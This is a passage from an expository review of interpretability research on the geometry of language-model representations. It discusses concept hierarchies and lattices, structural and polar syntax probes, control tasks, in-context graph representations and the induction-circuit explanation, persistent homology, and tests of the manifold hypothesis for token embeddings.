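The ratio fell steadily with distance, from 0.72–0.85 for a structure and its parent to 0.52–0.59 for an ancestor two steps away. But at equal distances, ancestors scored higher than unrelated structures in only 49 to 55 per cent of comparisons, where chance is 50. The ratio from a structure to its ancestor exceeded the reverse ratio for 54 to 59 per cent of pairs, also within the range of chance. Word statistics from the same texts, based on how often each word and word pair appears, showed the same fall with distance and did equally poorly on direction. When Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that these statistics explain, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

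These results don't rule out a modest effect, since the 95 per cent interval for one model's comparison of ancestors with unrelated structures runs from 43 to 66 per cent. The measure of direction tests little more than whether general concepts have shorter vectors than specific ones, as the theory of Park and colleagues predicts. This is because the dot product v_c·v_c′ is the same both ways, so the two ratios differ only in their denominators, and N_c′ is roughly the squared length of v_c′.

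Gangloff also applied their estimator to 32 of the structures. The cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's should be 0. It was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, close to the −0.71 for unrelated vectors of equal length. WordNet's words for animals include all its words for birds, but Gangloff's texts about groups are separate from the texts about abelian groups. Overlap like WordNet's produces right angles even in invented categories, so it may partly explain why the results differ.

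Studies of ordinary words also find that direction is harder to recover than relatedness. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) scored how well four types of model capture the direction of a relation. LLaMA had the highest score, 0.18, for the relation between specific and general terms. Synonyms, which have no direction, scored at most 0.04. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), classifiers had to identify the more general word in a pair. Swapping the words should reverse the answer, but it lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for pairs in one order and by 24 to 29 for pairs in the other. The classifiers had evidently learned something other than a reversible direction.

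### Recovering the direction

The models Gangloff studied distinguish a structure from the broader one that contains it. An abelian group is a group in which the order of combination does not matter. The integers under addition form an abelian group, but S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is not abelian. Gangloff recorded activations at the end of 2,604 statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. The most important statements are near misses like the S₃ example, where the object belongs only to the broader structure.

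Each test used a structure that was left out of the probe's training data. The probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85 per cent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98 per cent in the 32-billion one. A probe on word counts did worse than chance, at 20 per cent. The larger model's probe was right in all 72 matched comparisons between an instance of a structure and an object belonging only to that structure's parent.

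Ordinary concept vectors failed at the same task, but a vector defined differently did better. Gangloff took questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and recorded the activation at the object's name, which comes before the structure's name. The new vector is the average activation for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for those that don't. On objects left out of these averages, it ranked members above non-members 82 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 44 to 52 per cent for the ordinary concept vector. On longer texts about the objects, however, it still got at most two of six near-miss contrasts right.

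Both successes concern whether an object belongs to a structure, which is related to but different from whether one structure includes another. The probe is also applied after the model has processed a statement, so the model may work out the relation when a text raises it, without storing that relation in the relative positions of the two concepts.

### Inclusion, intersection and union

A geometry based on attributes can express inclusion directly. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each attribute m, such as "can fly", a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with the vector v has the attribute if

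v·d_m ≥ τ_m,

so each attribute cuts the space in two and keeps one side. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, which is how "bird of prey" comes to lie inside "bird".

The construction follows formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory in which a concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The objects are exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share. Suppose a dove flies, a wolf hunts and an eagle does both. One concept then contains the flyers, the dove and the eagle, and another contains the hunters, the wolf and the eagle. The intersection of the two concepts, called their meet, contains only the eagle. The smallest concept that covers both, called their join, contains all three animals. A set of concepts in which every pair has a meet and a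 join is a lattice.

Xiong proved that thresholded directions always produce a lattice. So does any table of objects and attributes, including one made from random vectors, so any evidence about language models has to come from the experiments. Xiong took nouns from five areas of WordNet, had GPT-4o list which attributes each one has, and fitted a direction for each attribute in three models. These directions recovered the attributes with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70 to 83 per cent, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for random directions.

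Xiong tested whether concept B includes concept A by scoring how far A has B's attributes, with more weight on the attributes that are strongest in B. Suppose, as a simplification, that attributes are either present or absent, and that "animal" requires movement while "bird" requires movement and flight. "Bird" has every attribute of "animal" and scores 1, while "animal" has half the attributes of "bird" and scores 0.5, so the score depends on the order of the concepts. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered WordNet's inclusions with an F1 of 77 per cent, against 67 for a simpler method based on averages and 47 for random directions. This suggests that attributes encoded in the activations can be used to recover which category includes the other, although GPT-4o chose the attributes.

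The results for meets and joins are harder to interpret. The published formula for a meet takes the smaller of the two concepts' scores on each attribute. For "bird" (flies 1, hunts 0) and "predator" (flies 0, hunts 1), the result has neither attribute, but a bird of prey has both. The words that ranked highest as the meet of "horse" and "zebra" included "pony", "stallion" and "foal". No animal is both a horse and a zebra, so these look more like words similar to "horse" than members of an intersection.

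### Where a geometry comes from and whether the model uses it

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports the second claim for word embeddings, which have no function beyond fitting co-occurrences. For language models, it shows that word statistics are enough to produce the geometry. A model could still learn a tree from co-occurrence and then use it in later computation. Only interventions can show whether it does, and Nava and Wyart made none.

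Gangloff's interventions had little effect. Adding the vector of a parent concept to the activations while a model generated text about the child concept raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. On unrelated prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", a second model that compared the texts detected no difference, although it detected a single sentence about the concept when Gangloff inserted one.

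Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, had more success by fitting directions to the step from child to parent. For prompts such as "Tokyo is part of", they fitted a linear map that approximates how the activation at "Tokyo" in an earlier layer determines the representation of "Japan" in a later one. Inverting this map gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of places. They did this for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested each map on branches of the hierarchy that were not used to fit it.

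In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75 per cent of the time. With the parents shuffled, accuracy was below 2 per cent in all four models studied. Subtracting the direction of the original parent and adding that of another made the new parent score above the old one in 56 per cent of cases, while random changes of the same size almost never worked. In Qwen3 14B, however, the directions identified the parents of organisms 80 per cent of the time but changed the answer in only 12 per cent of cases, so a model does not necessarily rely on a hierarchy that can be read from its representations. Directions fitted in one domain could often identify parents in another but rarely changed the answers there, which suggests that the models have no single set of directions for hierarchy.

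Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a place's country changes its region and continent. For example, after they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. In Llama 3.1 8B, across all places where the edit should change all three levels, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. If the model had inferred the continent from the edited country, the continent should change no more often than the country. More likely, the direction from one country to the other also runs from one continent to the other. The co-occurrence tree has the same property, because going from "bird" to "fish" leaves the coordinate that separates plants from animals unchanged, while going from "bird" to "flower" reverses its sign. An edit can therefore change all the levels consistently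 even if the model never infers one level from another.

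## Syntax as distances and angles

Each sentence has a tree that shows how its words depend on one another. Unlike the tree that puts "bird" under "animal", this one differs from sentence to sentence, so the model's stored word vectors cannot contain it. Researchers look for it with a probe, usually a linear map trained to predict the tree from the activations at the sentence's words. The main objection is that a probe might learn the grammar from its training examples instead of finding it in the activations.

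### One sentence and its tree

In "The cat chases the mouse", "the" is a determiner, "cat" and "mouse" are nouns, and "chases" is a verb. In a dependency tree, every word except one attaches to another word, called its head. Here "cat" and "mouse" attach to "chases" as its subject and object, and each "the" attaches to its noun. The distance between two words, counted in edges, is 1 for "cat" and "chases", 2 for "cat" and "mouse", and 4 for the two determiners.

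Words that are close in the sentence may be far apart in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but "was" is one edge from "chef" and four from "store". A model that predicts the next sentence has to work out that the chef needs food.

### The structural probe

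Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a single matrix B such that, for any two words i and j in the same sentence,

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j),

where h_i and h_j are the activations at the two words and d is their distance in the tree. Training reduces the average gap between the two sides on sentences that linguists have annotated. To read the tree of a new sentence, one joins all its words by the set of edges with the smallest total distance, known as the minimum spanning tree. Hewitt and Manning found such maps for BERT and for ELMo, another early language model, but not for baselines such as word vectors without context.

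The square matters because ordinary distances can't match a tree that branches. If "chases" is at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "mouse" at (0, 1), the squared distance between the nouns is 2, as in the tree, while their ordinary distance is only 1.41. To match the tree with ordinary distances, the three words would have to lie on a straight line with the verb in the middle. If we then attach "quickly" to the verb, it has to lie directly opposite both "cat" and "mouse", which is impossible. With squared distances, "quickly" can take a third perpendicular direction. If every edge is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them, by Pythagoras's theorem. A tree of n words has n − 1 edges, so it fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions.

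The evidence comes from a single linear map that works on many sentences outside its training data. A perfect fit to one sentence would not be evidence, because five activations almost always form a simplex, and a linear map can send the corners of a simplex anywhere, including to the positions for a wrong tree.

### The polar probe

The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one edge from the verb in either sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that distance marks whether a relation exists, while angle marks its type and direction. Write s = h_i − h_j for an edge between two related words. Their polar probe is again a single matrix B, and its training minimises

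L_S + 10·L_A, with L_A = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − δ)².

L_S is the structural probe's objective. The average in L_A runs over pairs of edges s and s′, and δ is 1 if they have the same type and 0 otherwise. All subject edges should therefore be parallel to one another and perpendicular to all object edges. A new edge gets the type whose average edge has the largest absolute cosine with it, and the sign of that cosine indicates which word is the head.

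The researchers trained the probe on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large, using about 16,600 annotated English sentences. They measured how often two edges of the same type have a higher cosine than two edges of different types, where chance is 50 per cent. The polar probe scored 95 per cent, the structural probe 74, the raw activations 80, and a polar probe trained on a model with random weights 50. Results were best at layer 16 in all three models, where the polar probe recovered the correct head and type for 63 per cent of edges in Llama 2, 61 per cent in Mistral and 70 per cent in BERT. In Llama 2 this was nearly twice the structural probe's score, although the two probes were about equally good at finding which words are related.

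The raw activations are the more informative comparison because the structural probe was not trained on the types. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the raw activations score well because words of the same part of speech lie close together. If nouns and verbs form separate clusters, every edge from a noun to a verb points roughly the same way. This separates subjects from determiners but not from objects, since subjects and objects both link a noun to a verb. Word order could separate subjects from objects, because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it.

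The two parts of the objective also conflict. In the example sentence, the steps from the nouns to their determiners must be parallel, which puts the two determiners at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4. The minimum spanning tree is still correct there, but in "big red dog" both adjectives would be at the same point, and the spanning tree would join them to each other. An exact polar code therefore can't represent every tree.

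### Where the probes fail

Much of a probe's score can come from word order alone. In the example sentence, the number of positions between two words has a rank correlation of 0.72 with their distance in the tree. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, where they applied structural probes to text and speech models. The rank correlation between the probe's distances and the tree's was 0.81 for Pythia 1.4B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.76 for a small model trained on English speech. Speech models trained only on French, music or environmental sounds also scored fairly well, but their distances matched a chain, in which each word is linked to the next, about as well as they matched the tree. Only the models trained on English speech matched the tree better than the chain.

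The text models' syntax scores soon stopped rising with model size, while their scores for the tree of noun meanings kept rising up to about 7 billion parameters. Orhan and colleagues could not establish whether syntax or word meaning appears first during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia and OLMo 3 acquire syntax before their representations of meaning become stable.

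Controlled sentences show the bias towards nearby words more directly. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on 80,000 artificial sentences. When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, a distance of only three words lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to attach "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It did worse when the verb form fitted both nouns. Word predictability made little difference, so the probes do not depend mainly on familiar word combinations. On ordinary text, the probes did much better than raw activations or a baseline that uses only word order, but they were no better than raw activations for very deeply nested words.

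These errors may come from the probe or from the model. Most edges in the training data link adjacent words, which biases the probe toward proximity, and a linear map would miss a tree that the model stores nonlinearly. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* notes that language models can choose the correct verb form even when other nouns come between the subject and the verb, so they may have information about the subject that the probe misses.

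Accuracy also depends on the type of relation. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 relations in five models with up to 6 billion parameters. Structural probes did best on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven." In BERT, the distance between the words and how varied the heads were in meaning explained 74 per cent of the differences in accuracy between relations. Relations with more varied heads were harder to recover, whereas a fully abstract representation of "subject of" should not depend on which verbs take the subject. The results did not hold in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so they depend on more than the co-occurrence statistics that can produce trees of word meanings.

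*Derivational Probing* (2025) found that, across BERT's layers, small groups of words in the tree come together first and the overall structure of the sentence follows. Vigneaux and colleagues similarly found that deeper layers better represent relations between distant words.

### How parts of speech are arranged

The evidence suggests that parts of speech occupy overlapping regions, each involving many directions, rather than having one direction each. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 word classes in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama 3 8B. For each class, they ranked the features by how strongly each one predicts it, then took just enough of the top features that at least one was active on 95 per cent of that class's words. Together, the 17 groups contained 498 of the roughly 131,000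 features, and 12 per cent of those 498 belonged to more than one group.

A classifier that used only these 498 features was right 87 per cent of the time, about as often as one that used all the features. One that used randomly chosen features was right 24 per cent of the time. The groups are therefore informative but not exclusive. Features for verbs, for example, also respond to nouns with the same form, such as "drink". Determiners and other classes with few members needed fewer features, which may only mean that each common word has its own feature.

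The starting word vectors, which contain no context, gave 88 per cent. The class of most words in ordinary text can evidently be identified from the word alone, so a high overall score is little evidence of what the model derives from the sentence. Words like "drink", whose class depends on context, would be a better test.

Older word embeddings have a similar arrangement. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) compared the main directions of variation within each part of speech and found that every class has some directions of its own. Proper nouns have by far the most, and verbs, adjectives and adverbs have the fewest. In *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech*, Milička, Kraus and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress embeddings from five languages into three dimensions that best distinguish the classes. Some words were typical of their class, and others lay on the boundary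 between two.

Several directions can also define a class together. In a small next-word prediction experiment, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that words with positive values on both leading dimensions were verbs. Further dimensions separated the verbs by tense, much as the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence tree split plants from animals before separating flowers from trees.

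Word classes also differ in how their activations change across layers. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, measured the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary, and how much each word's neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. In four models, the number of directions tended to rise and fall in earlier layers for function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than for nouns and verbs. A classifier given only these measurements distinguished function words from content words 88 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when the measurements were shuffled. Word frequency may account for part of the difference between classes, because a long document contains many copies of "the" but few of most nouns.

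### Control tasks

A probe that learns from labelled examples could memorise that "cat" is a noun without the activations representing nouns as a class. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. For dependency trees, the control task attaches each word, according to a random rule for that word, to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results for ELMo, in per cent, were:

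| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer barely improved the part-of-speech scores but made memorising much easier. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix. The structural probe's squared distance is a restricted form of this score, so the low selectivity in the third row is a reason for caution about the structural probe too.

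Researchers disagree about what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, though it can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation, unlike in real grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74 per cent of the random tags right and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations identify the word, so success on random tags depends on them as well as on the probe.

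Bondielli and colleagues' probe of Llama 3 scored 88 per cent on real tags and 54 per cent on random ones. The gap means the probe probably did not just memorise a list of words, but it does not show whether the model uses the information.

### Editing the tree

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT uses the syntax tree that a probe extracts from its activations. They chose sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted BERT's original activations step by step until the probe's output matched one of the trees, then ran the remaining layers to fill the gap. They repeated this for the other tree. Comparing the two edits is more informative than comparing an edited activation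 with the original, since any edit might disturb the model.

Edits based on the distance probe changed the words BERT predicted, which suggests that BERT uses something like distance in the tree. Edits based on a probe for a word's depth in the tree had little effect. The probes also recovered trees accurately from a version of BERT trained to answer questions, but the researchers found no evidence that this model used the syntactic information the probes extracted. The model may use a different copy of that information, or it may answer questions without it.

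The edits may also have produced activations that no real sentence produces, or changed whether the model treats the subject as singular or plural without changing its representation of the tree. BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides, so the result may not apply to models that predict the next word only from the preceding text. Vigneaux and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was still unproven whether models use the syntactic structure these probes detect.

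## Graphs, loops and local dimension

The structural probe compares distances between activations with distances in a syntax tree drawn by linguists. Some descriptions assume even less and use only which points are near each other. A graph lists the neighbours of each point, persistent homology detects whether neighbouring points form loops, and local dimension measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. These descriptions can apply where no circle or simplex fits, but unrelated causes can also more easily produce the same results.

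### A graph supplied in the prompt

In "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations", Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can take on the structure of a graph that appears only in the prompt. (The first author is not the Park who worked on category vectors.) The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long list of words with a random walk, which moves to a neighbouring word at each step. Llama 3.1 8B received the list without explanation and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

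The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 positions and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the list grew longer, the plot for layer 26 came to resemble the grid. When they used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

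They measured the match between activations and graph with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours in the graph have similar activations.

If the words on the path apple–car–bird–water are placed at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, each edge contributes 1. The sum counts every edge in both directions, so the energy is 6. Swapping "car" and "bird" raises the energy to 2 × (4 + 1 + 4) = 18. However, halving all the positions in the first arrangement lowers its energy to 1.5, and moving all four words to one point lowers it to 0. Later studies therefore divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, which is 40 for both arrangements. The first arrangement then scores 0.15 and the second 0.45. A random order scores 0.5 on average because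 three of the six pairs are edges.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the graph and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing, plotting them on their first two principal components produces a drawing of the graph. For a ring, the two coordinates are the slowest waves around it, which together trace a circle, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory of the months.

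Another experiment arranged the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and a ring in the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order, so the most prominent shape in a plot may not be the one relevant to the task.

### Copying as a simpler explanation

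A model can solve this task without representing the graph as a whole. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) attributes the result to a well-known copying mechanism. An attention head called a previous-token head copies information about each word into the next position. An induction head then finds earlier occurrences of the current word and predicts the word that followed. If "bird" came after "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid step in a random walk.

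Arditi reproduced the grid result and then switched off attention heads in Llama. Without intervention, the model gave valid neighbours about 90 per cent of the probability. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered this to about 40 per cent, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85. The grid still appeared in the plot without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

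This pattern suggests that the grid is a by-product of copying. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so the average activation for "apple" picks up a mixture of them all. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors, adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One such step produced a clear grid.

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a ring of ten words whose vectors e_i have length 1 and are all perpendicular. After mixing, word i has the vector

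e_i + ½e_(i−1) + ½e_(i+1).

The cosine similarity is 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for words further apart. The new vectors reflect the ring although each word was mixed only with its immediate neighbours.

Park and colleagues had considered copying, but they assumed that a model that copies would predict perfectly once it had seen a word once or twice. The observed accuracy did not follow that curve, which rules out immediate, perfect copying but not copying that improves with repetition. Arditi's account does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the list, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

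A by-product can still affect the output. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid from Llama's activations. This lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89 to 70 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. With the 32 strongest copying heads switched off, removing the grid subspace lowered that probability from 28 to 20 per cent, close to the chance level of about 19. The model therefore seems to use something in the subspace, perhaps the overall layout of the grid, or perhaps just the information about individual neighbours that the copying heads put there.

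Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that models use both copying and knowledge of the whole graph in parallel. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the two graphs were equally represented, they appeared in perpendicular subspaces, whereas the researchers expected copying to produce a single blend. But principal components are perpendicular by construction, and a blend of two sets of neighbours might still show each set in different components. Applying Arditi's mixing step to both graphs at once would provide a useful baseline.

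They also took the activation at the last word of a grid walk and inserted it into a ring walk that ended on the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that never occurred together in the ring walk. However, the model could have seen those pairs in the grid walk, and by a late layer the activation may already contain the predicted next word, however the model arrived at it. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations recovered 45 per cent of the preference, but had much less effect on the pairs missing from the ring walk.

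### Using the graph for a different task

If the model has a map of the grid, it should be able to answer questions it couldn't answer by copying. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B. They first put the walk in the user's message and the prediction in the model's reply, so that only a few formatting tokens separated them. The models did much worse than when they continued the walk directly, although their activations matched the graph equally well in both cases.

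In the second task, examples after the walk illustrated a rule such as "move two steps down", and the model had to apply it to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, models reached about 40 per cent accuracy, while simple guessing gives 33 per cent. In the one-step version, a model can get this score by picking any neighbour seen in the walk. In the two-step version, the prompt contained six of the eight possible examples, which use 12 of the 16 words. The question uses another, so a model can guess among the remaining three. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

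Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert". They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Outside researchers have no access to these models' activations, so the tests cannot show whether the activations contained a map.

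*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) later found that models use these representations better when up to 32 complete demonstrations precede the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples and answer, with the words in different places. Accuracy rose in nine models, but neither the Dirichlet energy nor the accuracy of a linear probe for the graph changed much. The models had apparently represented the graph equally well without demonstrations, so a low energy does not indicate whether a model can use the graph.

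To test whether the model uses the subspace that the probe identified, the researchers removed it. This lowered the probability of the correct answer more than removing a random subspace did, and the difference grew when the prompt included demonstrations. They acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating words already used. They also report that demonstrations shift the activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the graph's subspace. This is weak evidence on its own, because almost any random shift would also be nearly perpendicular to it.

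### Graphs read from the activations

*Geometry of Semantic Space* (Bounias and Ploux, 2026) compares a graph built from text with one built from the vectors of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, using contributions to a national debate in France. The nodes in both graphs are cliques, sets of words in which every pair occurs together more often than chance predicts, such as "dance", "opera" and "theatre". The text graph links cliques that co-occur strongly or share words, and the model graph links cliques with similar CamemBERT vectors.

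The co-occurrence graph and CamemBERT's graph agreed on a clique's nearest ten to fifteen neighbours but not much further. Among about 1,100 cliques around "ice floe, melt", the correlation between distance in the co-occurrence graph and similarity in CamemBERT was only −0.14, where close agreement would give a value near −1. In CamemBERT's graph, a few cliques had up to 100 neighbours and many had fewer than four, while no clique in the co-occurrence graph had more than 25.

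Some of this difference may have little to do with meaning. Most pairs of CamemBERT vectors had a cosine similarity near 0.9, so the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Subtracting the average vector first could change which cliques count as neighbours. The result also depends on the similarity threshold for joining two cliques.

### Loops at every distance

Persistent homology uses every distance threshold instead of choosing one. In the common Vietoris–Rips version, we join two points once their distance is at most ε, and fill in a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional simplex once all its edges are present. As ε grows, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the values of ε at which each piece or loop appears and disappears, and a barcode plots these intervals.

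Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 behave as follows:

| Distance ε | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | There are seven separate pieces |
| 0.87 | Neighbours join, leaving one piece with a loop |
| 1.56 | Points two steps apart join, and triangles such as Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday fill in, but the middle stays open |
| 1.95 | All remaining pairs join, and the loop fills in |

The loop lasts from 0.87 to 1.95, a long interval relative to the size of the circle, although no data lie between the seven points. If the points were all equally far apart, as seven random vectors nearly are, all the edges would appear at once and no loop would form. A long-lived loop among seven averages is therefore some evidence of a cyclic arrangement, but not of a continuous ring.

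The loop appears when the distance reaches the widest gap between neighboring points. With 100 equally spaced points, it appears at 0.06 and disappears at 1.75. If 99 of the gaps were small and one were 0.87 wide, the loop would not appear until 0.87. To distinguish a continuous ring from the seven states that Gupta and colleagues found, we need many individual activations rather than seven averages. If the states are separate, the activations would form seven pieces that stay separate over a wide range of distances before the loop appears. Activations that fill the ring well would join into one piece at a very small distance.

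The barcode does not depend on the labels, so it is the same whether the days lie around the circle in calendar order or in random order, and shuffling the labels is useless as a baseline. The barcode also does not distinguish a flat circle from a bent loop with similar distances between points, or show whether later layers use the loop.

A single outlier can make a loop hard to detect. An eighth point at the centre of the circle joins all seven others at a distance of 1 and completes a triangle with each neighbouring pair, so the loop lasts only from 0.87 to 1. Weakly active features could have this effect in a language model.

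### Persistent homology in language models

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used barcodes to track how representations changed in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning. They trained the models further on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. At regular intervals, they recorded the activation at the last token of each of the same 750 prompts and measured how much the barcode had changed.

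The loops changed most near the start of training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the changes were more concentrated in the first third of training than when the order of the checkpoints was shuffled. Simple measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre and the average distance between points, also detected this initial burst. The loops kept changing after those measures had settled, so they contain some further information. But Malhotra and colleagues did not link individual loops to concepts, and changes in a barcode alone don't show what a model has learned.

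Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, instead used topology as a training goal. Their method penalises a feature if the inputs that activate it are scattered, even if there are few of them. If the inputs lie on a circle, each feature should cover one arc, much as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku cover successive ranges of character counts. They proved that, under certain conditions, the inputs and the features then have similar barcodes. On BERT's token embeddings, the method produced features for years, family relations and place names, while a version without the penalty produced almost no interpretable features. The training goal imposes this organisation, so the result is not evidence that ordinary models have it.

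### Counting a token's neighbours

A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which gives a way to test for one without knowing its shape. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, applied this idea to token embeddings, a model's starting vectors. They counted the tokens N(r) within a distance r of a given token. On an evenly filled manifold of dimension d, this number grows in proportion to r^d, so

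log N(r) ≈ d·log r + constant.

The dimension is the slope of log N plotted against log r, where N is the number of points within radius r. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53, so increasing the radius by 10 per cent multiplies the count by about 156.

If the slope changes significantly as the radius grows, their manifold test rejects the token's neighbourhood. A second test allows for structure at two scales. A long, narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues model such cases with a fibre bundle, in which every point of a base space (the length of the strip) carries a copy of the same smaller space (its width). In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but never rise.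 It would rise for a point on the stick of a lollipop, because small balls around the point contain only the one-dimensional stick, while larger ones reach the two-dimensional disc.

Both tests assume a limit on how sharply the manifold bends. A rejection can therefore mean that the space is not a manifold or fibre bundle, or that it is one with very high curvature. Passing a test does not prove that the neighbourhood is regular.

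### Which tokens fail

Robinson and colleagues tested every token in four models at a significance level of 0.001. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows how many tokens would fail by chance at that level.

| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Fail fibre bundle test, small / large radius | Median dimension, small / large radius | 0.1 per cent of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
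| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 | 50 |

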